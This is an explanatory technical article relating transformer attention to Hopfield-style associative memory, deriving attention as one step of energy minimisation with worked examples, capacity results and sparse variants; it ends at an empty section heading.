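# Attention as associative memory: energy minimisation and the origin of the patterns stored in keys and values

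## Associative memory, energy and attention: the basic ideas

An associative memory returns a complete stored item when given part of it or a damaged copy. The best-known mathematical model is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. One step of attention has the same formula as one retrieval step of a modern Hopfield network, a later version that can store many more items. In this comparison, the vectors called keys and values correspond to the memory's contents.

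### Memory without addresses

A program retrieves an item from ordinary computer memory by giving its address. *An entropic associative memory* contrasts this with human and animal memory, where a word, an image or an odour is enough to start a chain of recollections. A memory that works from such cues is called content-addressable. Hopfield gave the example of a memory that stores the full reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. Wannier's name and the year should be enough to retrieve the rest, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even if the cue misspelled the name as "Vannier".

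Hopfield proposed to get this behaviour from physics. A particle that loses speed to friction in a landscape with two valleys comes to rest at the bottom of one of them. Its starting point corresponds to partial information and its resting point to the complete item. An energy function makes this precise by assigning a number to every state of the system, which moves only in ways that lower the number. A state that the motion leaves unchanged is a fixed point. If nearby states also end up there, the fixed point is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. A cue that contains errors still leads to the right item if it falls inside that item's basin. Hopfield added that a useful memory also requires being able to choose which states become stable.

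An autoassociative memory returns a stored pattern when given a noisy version of it. A heteroassociative memory returns a different vector paired with the cue, as when a face brings back a name. The distinction matters for attention because attention matches a query against one vector and returns another. An autoassociative memory can do the same job if the face and the name are stored as a single long pattern. The face then serves as an incomplete cue, and retrieval fills in the name.

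### Hopfield's network

The network has $N$ simple units, or neurons, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$. (Hopfield's paper used 0 and 1, but most later treatments use $\pm 1$ because the algebra is simpler.) To store $M$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^M$, one sets the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu, \qquad w_{ii} = 0.$$

Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two neurons if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if they differ. For one pattern, these contributions form the outer product of the pattern with itself, so the weight matrix is the sum of these outer products with the diagonal set to zero. No pattern can be read from a single weight. The rule is called Hebbian, after Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that joint activity changes the connection between neurons.

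Retrieval starts from the cue and updates one neuron at a time. The neuron's new value is the sign of a weighted sum over all the others:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} s_j, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(h_i).$$

The energy of a state is

$$E(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} s_i s_j .$$

Changing neuron $i$ from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ changes the energy by $-(s_i' - s_i)h_i$. The update flips a neuron only when its value differs from the sign of $h_i$, so each flip lowers the energy by $2|h_i|$. Since the network has a finite number of states, the updates must eventually stop at a fixed point.

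*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) lists the conditions behind this proof. The weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ must equal the weight from $j$ to $i$. The neurons must update one at a time, because simultaneous updates can leave the network alternating between two states. Even then, the proof shows only that the network reaches a local minimum, which may not be the pattern that the cue came from.

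A small case shows the mechanism. Take four neurons and the single pattern $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cue is $(1, 1, -1, 1)$, with an error in the last place. Of the six pairs of neurons, three agree with their weights and three disagree, so the energy is 0. Updating the fourth neuron gives

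$$h_4 = (-1)(1) + (-1)(1) + (1)(-1) = -3,$$

and the neuron flips to $-1$. The state is now the stored pattern, all six pairs agree with their weights, and the energy is $-6$. The order of updates makes no difference here. For the cue, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are $1$, $1$ and $-1$, which match the values those neurons already have, so nothing moves until the fourth neuron's turn.

The stored pattern's mirror image, $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$, is also a minimum with energy $-6$. A cue with two errors is equally far from both, so the first neuron to update determines which one the network reaches.

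### Why the classical network fills up

When the weights store many patterns, each one disturbs the recall of the others. Suppose the network is in the state $\xi^1$. That pattern contributes $N-1$ to the sum at each neuron, with the sign that keeps the neuron in its current state. The remaining patterns contribute crosstalk, which for random patterns behaves like noise with a typical size of $\sqrt{MN}$. The signal therefore exceeds the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{N/M}$. This factor depends only on the ratio of patterns to neurons, so capacity grows in proportion to $N$.

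Hopfield's simulations put the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns. With 100 neurons and 5 patterns, recall was almost always exact. With 15 patterns, about half of the stored states settled within five errors of the original and the rest ended in quite different states. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to derive a limit of $0.138N$. Up to this limit, each pattern has a stable state very close to it, with at most about 1.5% of its entries wrong, but beyond the limit no such state exists. The simple noise estimate misses this collapse because it ignores the noise that each flipped neuron adds at the others. At the limit, it predicts that crosstalk will flip fewer than 0.4% of the neurons.

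The number of patterns a network can store also depends on how much error is allowed. Amit and colleagues found that the limit falls to about $N/(2 \ln N)$ if every entry has to be right. For a thousand neurons, that is roughly 72 patterns, compared with 138 with small errors.

All of these figures assume random patterns, and similar patterns are harder to keep apart. Hopfield tested this by placing an eighth pattern close to one of seven others in a network of 100 neurons. When the two differed in 30 entries, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, their minima were usually distinct but displaced, and when they differed in 10, the minima often fused. In work on modern networks, a fixed point that blends several similar patterns is called a metastable state. Adding patterns beyond the network's limit makes all the patterns irretrievable, old and new, unless the network has some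 way of forgetting. Hopfield found that capping each weight at $\pm 3$ was enough for the network to keep recent patterns and lose older ones.

### Steeper energies

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the crosstalk problem to the shape of the energy. Apart from a constant, the classical energy is a sum over patterns of $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\xi^\mu \cdot s)^2$, where the dot product $\xi^\mu \cdot s$ measures how well the state matches pattern $\mu$. A square grows slowly enough for many poor matches to outweigh one good match. They replaced it with a steeper function $F$:

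$$E(s) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{M} F(\xi^\mu \cdot s), \qquad F(x) = x^n.$$

With 100 neurons, a perfect match scores 100, while an unrelated random pattern typically scores about 10 or −10. Squaring the scores makes the perfect match count 100 times as much as the poor one, and cubing them makes it count 1,000 times as much. Raising the scores to the power $n$ therefore increases the capacity to the order of $N^{n-1}$ patterns, if small errors are acceptable. A network with a cubic energy can store on the order of $N^2$ patterns, although the constant in front shrinks as $n$ increases. These networks are called dense associative memories or modern Hopfield networks.

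A year later Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, took $F(x) = e^x$ and proved that the number of random patterns can grow exponentially, up to just under $2^{N/2}$. That is the square root of the number of the network's possible states, as Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) note in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*. The network can also correct errors while storing exponentially many patterns, though the exponent is smaller. For any fixed fraction of wrong entries below one half, it can recover the patterns after one update of each neuron. With 10% of the entries wrong, the bound is about $e^{0.18N}$. The result holds only in the limit of large $N$, but for 100 neurons the formula gives about 100 million patterns.

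The extra capacity requires more storage. The classical network stores all its patterns in one table of $N^2$ weights. The direct way to implement a steep energy is to keep every pattern in an explicit list and compare the state with each one, so the number of parameters grows with the number of patterns, as Dehghani points out. Circuits that add a layer of hidden neurons have had a similar limit, since the number of patterns they can store grows at most in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a design without this limit. The explicit list is the relevant form for the comparison with transformers, because attention also compares a cue with every entry in a list.

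Krotov and Hopfield also used training to set the patterns in the memory. To recognise handwritten digits, they started with 2,000 random patterns and adjusted them with backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, until the classification error was small. Each pattern had 784 entries for the pixels of an image and ten for its label, so the network could classify an image by filling in the missing label in one update. With a cubic energy, every network in their comparison had a test error below 1.6%, about the best published result at the time for backpropagation alone. The learned patterns resembled features shared by several digits at low $n$ and whole, blurred digits at high $n$, but were not copies of training images.

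### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (512 numbers long in the original base model). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. Each step adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. The running total for a token is called the residual stream, a term from the framework that Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues set out in 2021. According to the notes on that framework in *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection (a multiplication by a matrix) and writes to it by addition.

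In the attention step, the model multiplies each token's current vector by three trained matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may use, divides the results by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The scores 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the values in these proportions. For all tokens at once, with queries, keys and values as the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

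$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

If the three scores in the example were three times as large, the weights would be 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. In an associative memory, the factor that multiplies the scores is the inverse temperature, $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ makes retrieval more selective. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for training to work well. The exponential in the softmax favours the best match, much as the exponential energy of 2017 does. The modern Hopfield network that reproduces the attention formula has continuous states and an energy built from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

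A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own trained matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with keys of length 64, and another matrix combined their outputs. Different heads can draw on different tokens, whose information a single head would blur by averaging.

A model that generates text also needs causal masking, which restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. The model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. As a result, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software can keep them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. In an ordinary transformer, each token adds one key-value pair to the cache for every head in every layer.

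The feed-forward step works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. This step can also be regarded as a memory, because Krotov and Hopfield showed that one update of a dense associative memory is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer whose weights are the stored patterns. The associations stored in the weights form a parametric memory, which is the same for every input. The associations in keys and values form an in-context memory, which the model builds from the current input and keeps only while processing that input.

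Transformers can also adapt to a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For instance, given a few English words with their French translations, a language model will usually translate the next English word, even without an instruction to do so. Any account of attention as memory has to fit this ability, because the model must hold what it picks up from the examples in its activations, not its parameters.

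### Where the stored patterns come from

Before retrieval begins in a Hopfield network, someone chooses the patterns and the outer-product rule writes them into the weights, which stay fixed while the state changes. Hopfield assumed that earlier experience or inheritance had already produced the right weights. Dehghani similarly criticises the Hebbian rule for presupposing access to the patterns without explaining how they reach the network or how interference among them is controlled over time.

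A transformer computes its stored patterns rather than being given a list of them. Training fixes the matrices that produce the keys and values, but the keys and values also depend on the input, and in self-attention they come from the previous layer's output. The model builds the memory and reads from it in the same forward pass, and a different prompt yields a different memory. The attention formula accepts any keys and values, so its agreement with Hopfield retrieval does not explain how a transformer comes to have useful ones.

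The patterns stored in keys and values could come from four places. Training may have put them into the model's weights, so that the input only selects among them. The tokens of the prompt may themselves be the patterns, with each token's key and value being a lightly processed copy of that token. Earlier layers may have composed the patterns by combining information from several tokens before a later layer retrieves it. Or an explicit update rule may write them during inference, changing the memory as each new input arrives.

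## Deriving attention as one step of energy minimisation

Attention retrieves patterns by the same rule whichever of these sources supplies them, and the rule moves the query to a state of lower energy. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) derived this result by extending the 2017 exponential network from binary to real-valued states. The extension was necessary because backpropagation requires differentiable functions, and a state that jumps between $+1$ and $-1$ has no gradient.

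### The energy

The memory holds $N$ patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$, so $N$ now counts patterns and not neurons. Each pattern is a vector of $d$ real numbers. The patterns form the columns of a matrix $X$, the longest has length $M$, and $\xi$ is the state, which starts as the query. The energy is

$$E(\xi) = -\operatorname{lse}(\beta, X^\top \xi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^\top \xi + \beta^{-1}\ln N + \tfrac{1}{2}M^2 .$$

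The vector $X^\top\xi$ lists the dot products of the state with every pattern, and lse is the log-sum-exp function:

$$\operatorname{lse}(\beta, z) = \beta^{-1} \ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta z_i}.$$

The log-sum-exp function $\beta^{-1}\log\sum_i \exp(\beta s_i)$ acts as a smooth maximum of the scores $s_i$. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 it gives 2.41 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.00 at $\beta = 10$. The first term of the energy is the negative of this function, so it is low when the state matches at least one pattern well.

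The 2017 energy was $-\sum_i e^{x_i^\top \xi}$. Ramsauer and colleagues took the logarithm of the sum and added $\tfrac{1}{2}\xi^\top\xi$. A binary state has a fixed length, but a continuous state could lower the first term without limit by growing longer. The quadratic term prevents this because it grows faster than any dot product. The last two terms do not depend on $\xi$ and only shift the energy so that it is never negative.

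If all the patterns have the same length, the energy depends only on how far the state is from each of them:

$$E(\xi) = -\beta^{-1} \ln \left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert x_i - \xi\rVert^2} \right).$$

Each pattern contributes a well centred on itself, about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ wide. The wells merge unless they are narrow compared with the distances between patterns.

### The gradient and the update

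By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-sum-exp term is

$$\nabla_\xi \operatorname{lse}(\beta, X^\top \xi) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{\beta x_i^\top \xi}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j^\top \xi}} = Xp, \qquad p = \operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi).$$

The logarithm turns the sum of exponentials into a denominator, and that is where the softmax comes from. The quadratic term has gradient $\xi$, so

$$\nabla E(\xi) = \xi - Xp .$$

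Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ replaces $\xi$ by $\xi - \eta(\xi - Xp)$, which equals $(1-\eta)\xi + \eta Xp$. At $\eta = 1$ the old state drops out and leaves

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X \operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi).$$

The new state is a weighted average of the patterns, and the old state affects it only through the weights. The gradient is zero exactly when $\xi = Xp$, so the fixed points of the update are the stationary points of the energy.

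### Why a full step never raises the energy

Gradient descent usually needs small steps, because a large one can overshoot the minimum and land higher up. A step of size one is safe here because of how the energy curves. The matrix of second derivatives of the log-sum-exp term is

$$\beta\, X\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)X^\top = \beta \operatorname{Var}_p[x],$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_p[x]$ is the covariance matrix of the patterns when pattern $i$ has probability $p_i$. A covariance matrix never has negative eigenvalues, so lse is convex and $-\operatorname{lse}$ is concave. The energy is thus the sum of a convex part, $\tfrac{1}{2}\xi^\top\xi$, and a concave part, $-\operatorname{lse}$.

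Ramsauer and colleagues recognised the update as the concave-convex procedure, a standard method for minimising such sums. A concave function lies below each of its tangents. Replacing $-\operatorname{lse}$ by its tangent at the current state $\xi^t$ therefore gives an upper bound on the whole energy:

$$E(\xi) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \xi - Xp^t \rVert^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad p^t = \operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi^t).$$

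The bound is a round bowl that touches the energy at $\xi^t$ and has its lowest point at $Xp^t$. Moving there lowers the bowl by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \xi^t - Xp^t\rVert^2$. The energy starts level with the bowl and ends at or below it, so it falls by at least as much:

$$E(\xi^t) - E(\xi^{t+1}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \xi^{t+1} - \xi^t \rVert^2 .$$

The concave-convex step and the gradient step of size one are therefore the same update. Hopfield's 1982 proof relied on updating one neuron at a time, but this one holds when every entry of the state changes at once.

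The inequality also gives most of the convergence result. The energy starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, so the squared step lengths sum to at most twice the starting energy, and the steps shrink towards zero. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that every limit point of the sequence is a stationary point of the energy. If only finitely many stationary points share the final energy, the state converges to one of them. Otherwise it could in principle keep drifting in ever smaller steps along a connected set of stationary points with equal energy.

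These results hold for any patterns and any positive $\beta$. As in Hopfield's network, they do not guarantee that the state reaches the right pattern. Here the stationary point may even be a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others.

### From the update to the attention formula

To reach attention, Ramsauer and colleagues started from raw vectors: $y_i$ for the stored items and $r_i$ for the queries. Trained matrices map both into a shared space of dimension $d_k$, so that $x_i = W_K^\top y_i$ and $\xi_i = W_Q^\top r_i$. With the raw vectors as the rows of $Y$ and $R$, the keys are $K = YW_K = X^\top$ and the queries are $Q = RW_Q$. Applying the update once to every query gives, in rows,

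$$\operatorname{softmax}(\beta\, QK^\top)\,K .$$

Multiplying by another matrix $W_V$ and writing $V = KW_V$ gives $\operatorname{softmax}(\beta\, QK^\top)V$, which is the attention formula when $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$. A real transformer computes its values with a separate matrix, so they need not be functions of its keys.

Each query is a separate state moving on the same energy landscape, whose shape depends only on the keys. With causal masking, each token has its own landscape, determined by the keys up to its position.

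The selectivity of retrieval depends on the lengths of the keys and queries as well as on $\beta$. Doubling the length of every key and query multiplies each dot product by four, which has the same effect on the weights as multiplying $\beta$ by four. If keys and queries have length $M$, selectivity depends on $\beta M^2$. The original transformer's 64-dimensional keys give $\beta = 1/8$, which would probably be too small for selective retrieval with unit vectors, but vectors of length 5.7 at this $\beta$ behave like unit vectors at $\beta = 4$. A transformer can therefore make a head more or less selective by changing the size of its keys and queries, even though the formula fixes $\beta$.

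### A worked example

Take the patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the query $(0.8, 0.3)$. The dot products are 0.8, 0.3 and $-0.8$.

At $\beta = 4$ the softmax receives 3.2, 1.2 and $-3.2$ and returns the weights 0.880, 0.119 and 0.001. The new state is

$$0.880\,(1,0) + 0.119\,(0,1) + 0.001\,(-1,0) \approx (0.88,\ 0.12).$$

At $\beta = 1$ the weights are 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and the new state is about $(0.44, 0.34)$. Further updates give the following states and energies.

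| Updates | State at $\beta = 4$ | Energy | State at $\beta = 1$ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.800, 0.300) | 0.3076 | (0.800, 0.300) | 0.5712 |
| 1 | (0.878, 0.119) | 0.2772 | (0.441, 0.335) | 0.4723 |
| 2 | (0.953, 0.046) | 0.2701 | (0.253, 0.389) | 0.4422 |
| 3 | (0.973, 0.026) | 0.2697 | (0.145, 0.417) | 0.4324 |
| Limit | (0.978, 0.021) | 0.2696 | (0, 0.436) | 0.4277 |

For $\beta = 4$, the state moves right and down from the query and stops just short of the pattern $(1,0)$. For $\beta = 1$, it moves left and slightly upwards, in steps that shrink by a little under half each time, until it reaches the vertical axis. There it is a blend of all three patterns, with weights 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28.

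At $\beta = 1$ every starting point converges to this blend, so a network that iterates to convergence retains no information about the query. After one update, the output still leans towards $(1,0)$, the pattern closest to the query. A transformer layer applies only one update, so its output in this regime still depends on the query.

### Separation and retrieval in one update

Neural network layers run once per pass, so Ramsauer and colleagues needed to know when a single update is enough. The answer depends on how well a pattern stands apart from the others, which they measured by its separation:

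$$\Delta_i = x_i^\top x_i - \max_{j \ne i} x_i^\top x_j .$$

A pattern's separation is the gap between its match with itself and its best match with any other pattern. For patterns of equal length, it is half the squared distance to the nearest neighbour. In the worked example, each of the three patterns has a separation of 1.

The error bound follows from the softmax in a few lines. Suppose that the query's score with $x_i$ exceeds its score with every other pattern by at least $c$. Each of the other patterns then receives a weight of at most $e^{-\beta c}$, so together they receive at most $(N-1)e^{-\beta c}$. The output therefore lies within $2(N-1)e^{-\beta c}M$ of $x_i$. If the query is at a distance $\lVert \xi - x_i \rVert$ from the pattern, each score can differ from the pattern's own score by at most $\lVert \xi - x_i \rVert M$, so $c$ is at least $\Delta_i - 2\lVert \xi - x_i \rVert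 M$. Substituting this gives

$$\lVert \xi^{\text{new}} - x_i \rVert \;\le\; 2(N-1)M \exp\!\big(-\beta(\Delta_i - 2\lVert \xi - x_i \rVert M)\big).$$

The theorem on retrieval error has this form, except that the exponent uses either the query's distance from $x_i$ or the nearby fixed point's distance from $x_i$, whichever is larger. The error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, provided the query is within $\Delta_i/(2M)$ of $x_i$. A second theorem bounds the distance between the output and the fixed point with the same exponential.

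The bounds are loose in the worked example, where the query is 0.36 away from $(1,0)$. At $\beta = 4$ the bound on the error after one update is 1.31, which is larger than the norm of the patterns, while the actual error is 0.17. At $\beta = 20$ the bound is 0.015 and the actual error is about 0.00006.

Another condition ensures that a pattern has a fixed point of its own nearby:

$$\Delta_i \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\beta N} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(2(N-1)N\beta M^2\big).$$

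If this condition holds, the update maps a small ball around $x_i$ into itself and brings any query in the ball closer to a single fixed point inside it. Because $N$ appears inside a logarithm, doubling the number of patterns raises the required separation by only about $1.4/\beta$. This logarithmic dependence also underlies the theorem that the number of random patterns a network can store grows exponentially with the dimension.

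The ball has radius $1/(\beta N M)$, so it shrinks as patterns accumulate. With the three patterns of the example, the condition requires $\beta$ of at least 4.7, which gives a radius of 0.07. The query in the example is five times further away, yet retrieval already works at $\beta = 4$. The condition is therefore sufficient for retrieval but far from necessary.

All of these guarantees assume a given separation between the stored patterns, which in a transformer are the keys. An account of where keys come from therefore has to explain how keys for different items end up far enough apart, as well as what information they carry.

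### One pattern, a blend or an overall average

The number of fixed points depends on the balance between two terms in the energy, as rewritten in *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024). The first term is half the squared distance from the state to the mean of all patterns, and it pulls the state towards that mean. The second pushes the softmax weights away from uniform, and so pushes the state towards individual patterns. This second effect strengthens as $\beta$ grows, and when $\beta$ is close to zero only the pull towards the mean remains.

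If the state moves slightly, the output of the update moves by that change multiplied by $\beta$ times the covariance matrix $\operatorname{Var}_p[x]$. Wherever this factor is below one in every direction, the update brings nearby states closer together, and they converge to a single point. Ramsauer and colleagues used this to describe three kinds of fixed point.

When one pattern has almost all the weight, the variance is close to zero and the fixed point is stable. The fixed point lies near the pattern but not exactly on it, because the softmax always leaves some weight on the other patterns. In the example at $\beta = 4$, the fixed point $(0.978, 0.021)$ is 0.03 from $(1,0)$. At $\beta = 8$, the distance is about 0.0005.

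Let $m$ be the largest distance from any pattern to the mean of all patterns. If $\beta m^2 < 1$, the network has only one fixed point, a weighted average of all the patterns, and every query converges to it. In the example $m^2$ is 1.11, so the condition holds for $\beta$ below about 0.9, though the network still has only one fixed point at $\beta = 1$. The fixed point need not be the plain mean. For the three patterns, the mean is $(0, 0.33)$ but the fixed point at $\beta = 1$ is $(0, 0.436)$, because a state nearer to $(0,1)$ gives that pattern more weight. If the mean is the zero vector, it is a fixed point, though not always a stable one.

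When a few patterns are close to each other and far from the rest, the state settles near the group's average, which is called a metastable state. If we add a fourth pattern, $(0.96, 0.28)$, to the example, the same query at $\beta = 4$ converges to about $(0.96, 0.16)$, close to the midpoint between the new pattern and $(1,0)$. Starting exactly at $(1,0)$ leads to the same place, so the network no longer retrieves the two patterns separately. They regain separate fixed points only when $\beta$ exceeds about 50.

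A metastable state is an error if the task is to recover one item, but it can be useful in attention, where a head may need to combine information from several related tokens. Ramsauer and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads in pretrained BERT models, which are transformers trained to fill in missing words. For each head, they counted the smallest number of tokens whose weights add up to 0.90. In the lower layers, many heads needed more than half of all tokens. The middle layers often had some heads that needed at most 1/32 of the tokens and others that needed between 1/8 and 1/2. In the last layers, most heads needed between 1/32 and 1/8, which is 16 to 64 tokens in an input of 512.

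They interpreted these groups as global averages and metastable states of different sizes. However, the count comes from the weights of a single update, and the example at $\beta = 1$ shows that a state can still be far from its fixed point after one update. The count therefore measures how many patterns a head mixes, not where repeated updates would lead.

The energy can also have minima that correspond to no pattern or obvious group. Its minima are the peaks of a weighted sum of Gaussian bell curves, one centred on each pattern with variance $1/\beta$. Ramsauer and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams that such a sum can have more peaks than bell curves. The link to probability also suggests sampling from the energy instead of minimising it, as *Stochastic Attention* (2026) does. The usual sampling method, Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each downhill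 step, so the state keeps moving among the low-energy regions and produces variations on the stored patterns.

### Neuron layers and Lagrangians

The derivation so far starts from one particular energy. Krotov and Hopfield later gave a general recipe that produces an energy and an update together, and Krotov and colleagues present it in their 2025 tutorial as a set of building blocks. A neuron layer has an internal state $x$ and an output $\hat{x}$. A convex function $L$, called the Lagrangian of the layer, determines both the output and the layer's energy:

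$$\hat{x} = \nabla L(x), \qquad E_{\text{layer}} = x^\top \hat{x} - L(x).$$

The choice of $L$ determines the layer's activation function. Choosing $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$ makes the output equal to the state, and choosing $L = \operatorname{lse}(\beta, x)$ makes the output $\operatorname{softmax}(\beta x)$. Layer normalisation, which transformers use to keep vectors at a standard scale, also has a Lagrangian.

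Layers interact through synapses, and each synapse has an energy that depends on the outputs of the layers it connects. The total energy is the sum over all layers and synapses. Every layer then follows the rule

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\partial E_{\text{total}}}{\partial \hat{x}},$$

where $\tau$ sets the layer's speed. Along any such path the total energy changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dE_{\text{total}}}{dt} = -\sum_{\text{layers}} \tau\, \frac{dx}{dt}^{\!\top} \nabla^2 L(x)\, \frac{dx}{dt} \;\le\; 0 .$$

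The energy falls because the Lagrangians are convex, whatever the synapses are. A designer can therefore combine layers and synapses freely without a new proof each time.

Attention needs two layers. One holds the state $\xi$ and has the quadratic Lagrangian. The other has one neuron per stored pattern, with internal state $h$ and output $p = \operatorname{softmax}(\beta h)$. A synapse with energy $-p^\top X^\top \xi$ connects them. The total energy is

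$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 + \big[h^\top p - \operatorname{lse}(\beta, h)\big] - p^\top X^\top \xi ,$$

and the two layers obey

$$\tau_h \frac{dh}{dt} = X^\top \xi - h, \qquad \tau_\xi \frac{d\xi}{dt} = Xp - \xi .$$

If the pattern neurons react much faster than the state, $h$ settles at $X^\top\xi$. The terms $h^\top p$ and $p^\top X^\top \xi$ then cancel, and the energy reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 - \operatorname{lse}(\beta, X^\top\xi)$, which is the modern Hopfield energy without its constants. With $\tau_\xi = 1$, replacing the continuous motion with one time step of length one gives $\xi^{\text{new}} = Xp$.

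In this picture, each hidden neuron represents one pattern, and the softmax makes the neurons compete. The matrix $X$ connects the state to these neurons in both directions. It compares the state with the patterns, then feeds the patterns back into the state, weighted by the softmax. This two-way connection plays the role of the symmetric weights in Hopfield's network.

The general proof applies to continuous time and does not show that a step of length one lowers the energy, because a step that long can overshoot. For attention, the concave-convex argument proves that it does. A network built from other Lagrangians and synapses needs either small time steps or its own proof.

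### Sparse weights and exact retrieval

Softmax retrieval is only approximate because no weight is ever exactly zero. Santos and colleagues removed this limit by changing the function that turns scores into weights. Softmax can be defined as the solution of an optimisation problem. For scores $z$, it selects the weights $p$ that maximise

$$p^\top z - \Omega(p), \qquad \Omega(p) = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

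among all non-negative weights that add up to one. The term $\Omega$ penalises concentrated weights, and replacing it with another convex function gives a different rule. The general energy and update are

$$E(\xi) = -\Omega^*(X^\top \xi) + \Psi(\xi), \qquad \xi^{\text{new}} = \nabla\Psi^*\!\big(X\,\nabla\Omega^*(X^\top\xi)\big).$$

Here $\Omega^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\Omega$, which is the maximum value of the optimisation problem as a function of the scores. With the $\Omega$ above, it is the log-sum-exp function. $\Psi$ determines how the result is transformed afterwards, and $\Psi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2$ leaves it unchanged. The concave-convex argument still applies because $-\Omega^*$ is concave and $\Psi$ is convex.

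Choosing $\Omega(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p \rVert^2$ gives sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from all scores and sets any negative result to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the weights sum to one. Hu and colleagues proposed the corresponding Hopfield network in 2023. In the worked example at $\beta = 4$, the scores are 3.2, 1.2 and $-3.2$, so the threshold is 2.2 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. The output is exactly $(1,0)$ after one update.

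Whether this happens depends on the margin $m$, the lead over the runner-up at which the top score receives all the weight. Sparsemax has a margin of 1. It belongs to a family called entmax, with a parameter $\alpha$ and a margin of $1/(\alpha - 1)$. Sparsemax is the case $\alpha = 2$, and softmax is the case $\alpha = 1$, where no lead is large enough. For any rule with a margin, and any pattern that is not itself a blend of the others, Santos and colleagues proved three results:

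- The pattern is exactly a fixed point if and only if $\Delta_i \ge m/\beta$.
- One update returns the pattern exactly if the query's score with it leads every other score by at least $m/\beta$.
- If all patterns have length $M$ and $\Delta_i \ge m/\beta + 2M\epsilon$, one update returns the pattern exactly from any query within a distance $\epsilon$ of it.

Unlike the softmax conditions, these do not depend on the number of patterns. They cover the worked example at $\beta = 4$, where the last result guarantees exact retrieval from any query within 0.375 of a pattern, and the query is 0.36 away. At $\beta = 1$ the lead is too small, and sparsemax returns the blend $(0.75, 0.25)$, which further updates leave unchanged.

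Sparse weights therefore still allow blends, but avoiding them takes less sharpness. The nearby patterns $(1,0)$ and $(0.96, 0.28)$, whose separation is 0.04, both become exact fixed points under sparsemax at $\beta = 25$, half the value at which softmax begins to distinguish them. Santos and colleagues also used blends deliberately. By changing the set of allowed weights, they built networks that retrieve a chosen number of patterns together, or that favour patterns stored next to each other in a sequence.

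Santos and colleagues included normalisation in the same framework. They derived the function $\Psi$ that makes layer normalisation the last part of the update, so that the combined operation still lowers an explicit energy. Retrieval in one update is still exact if the stored patterns have already been normalised in the same way.

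## Where real transformers depart from the energy model

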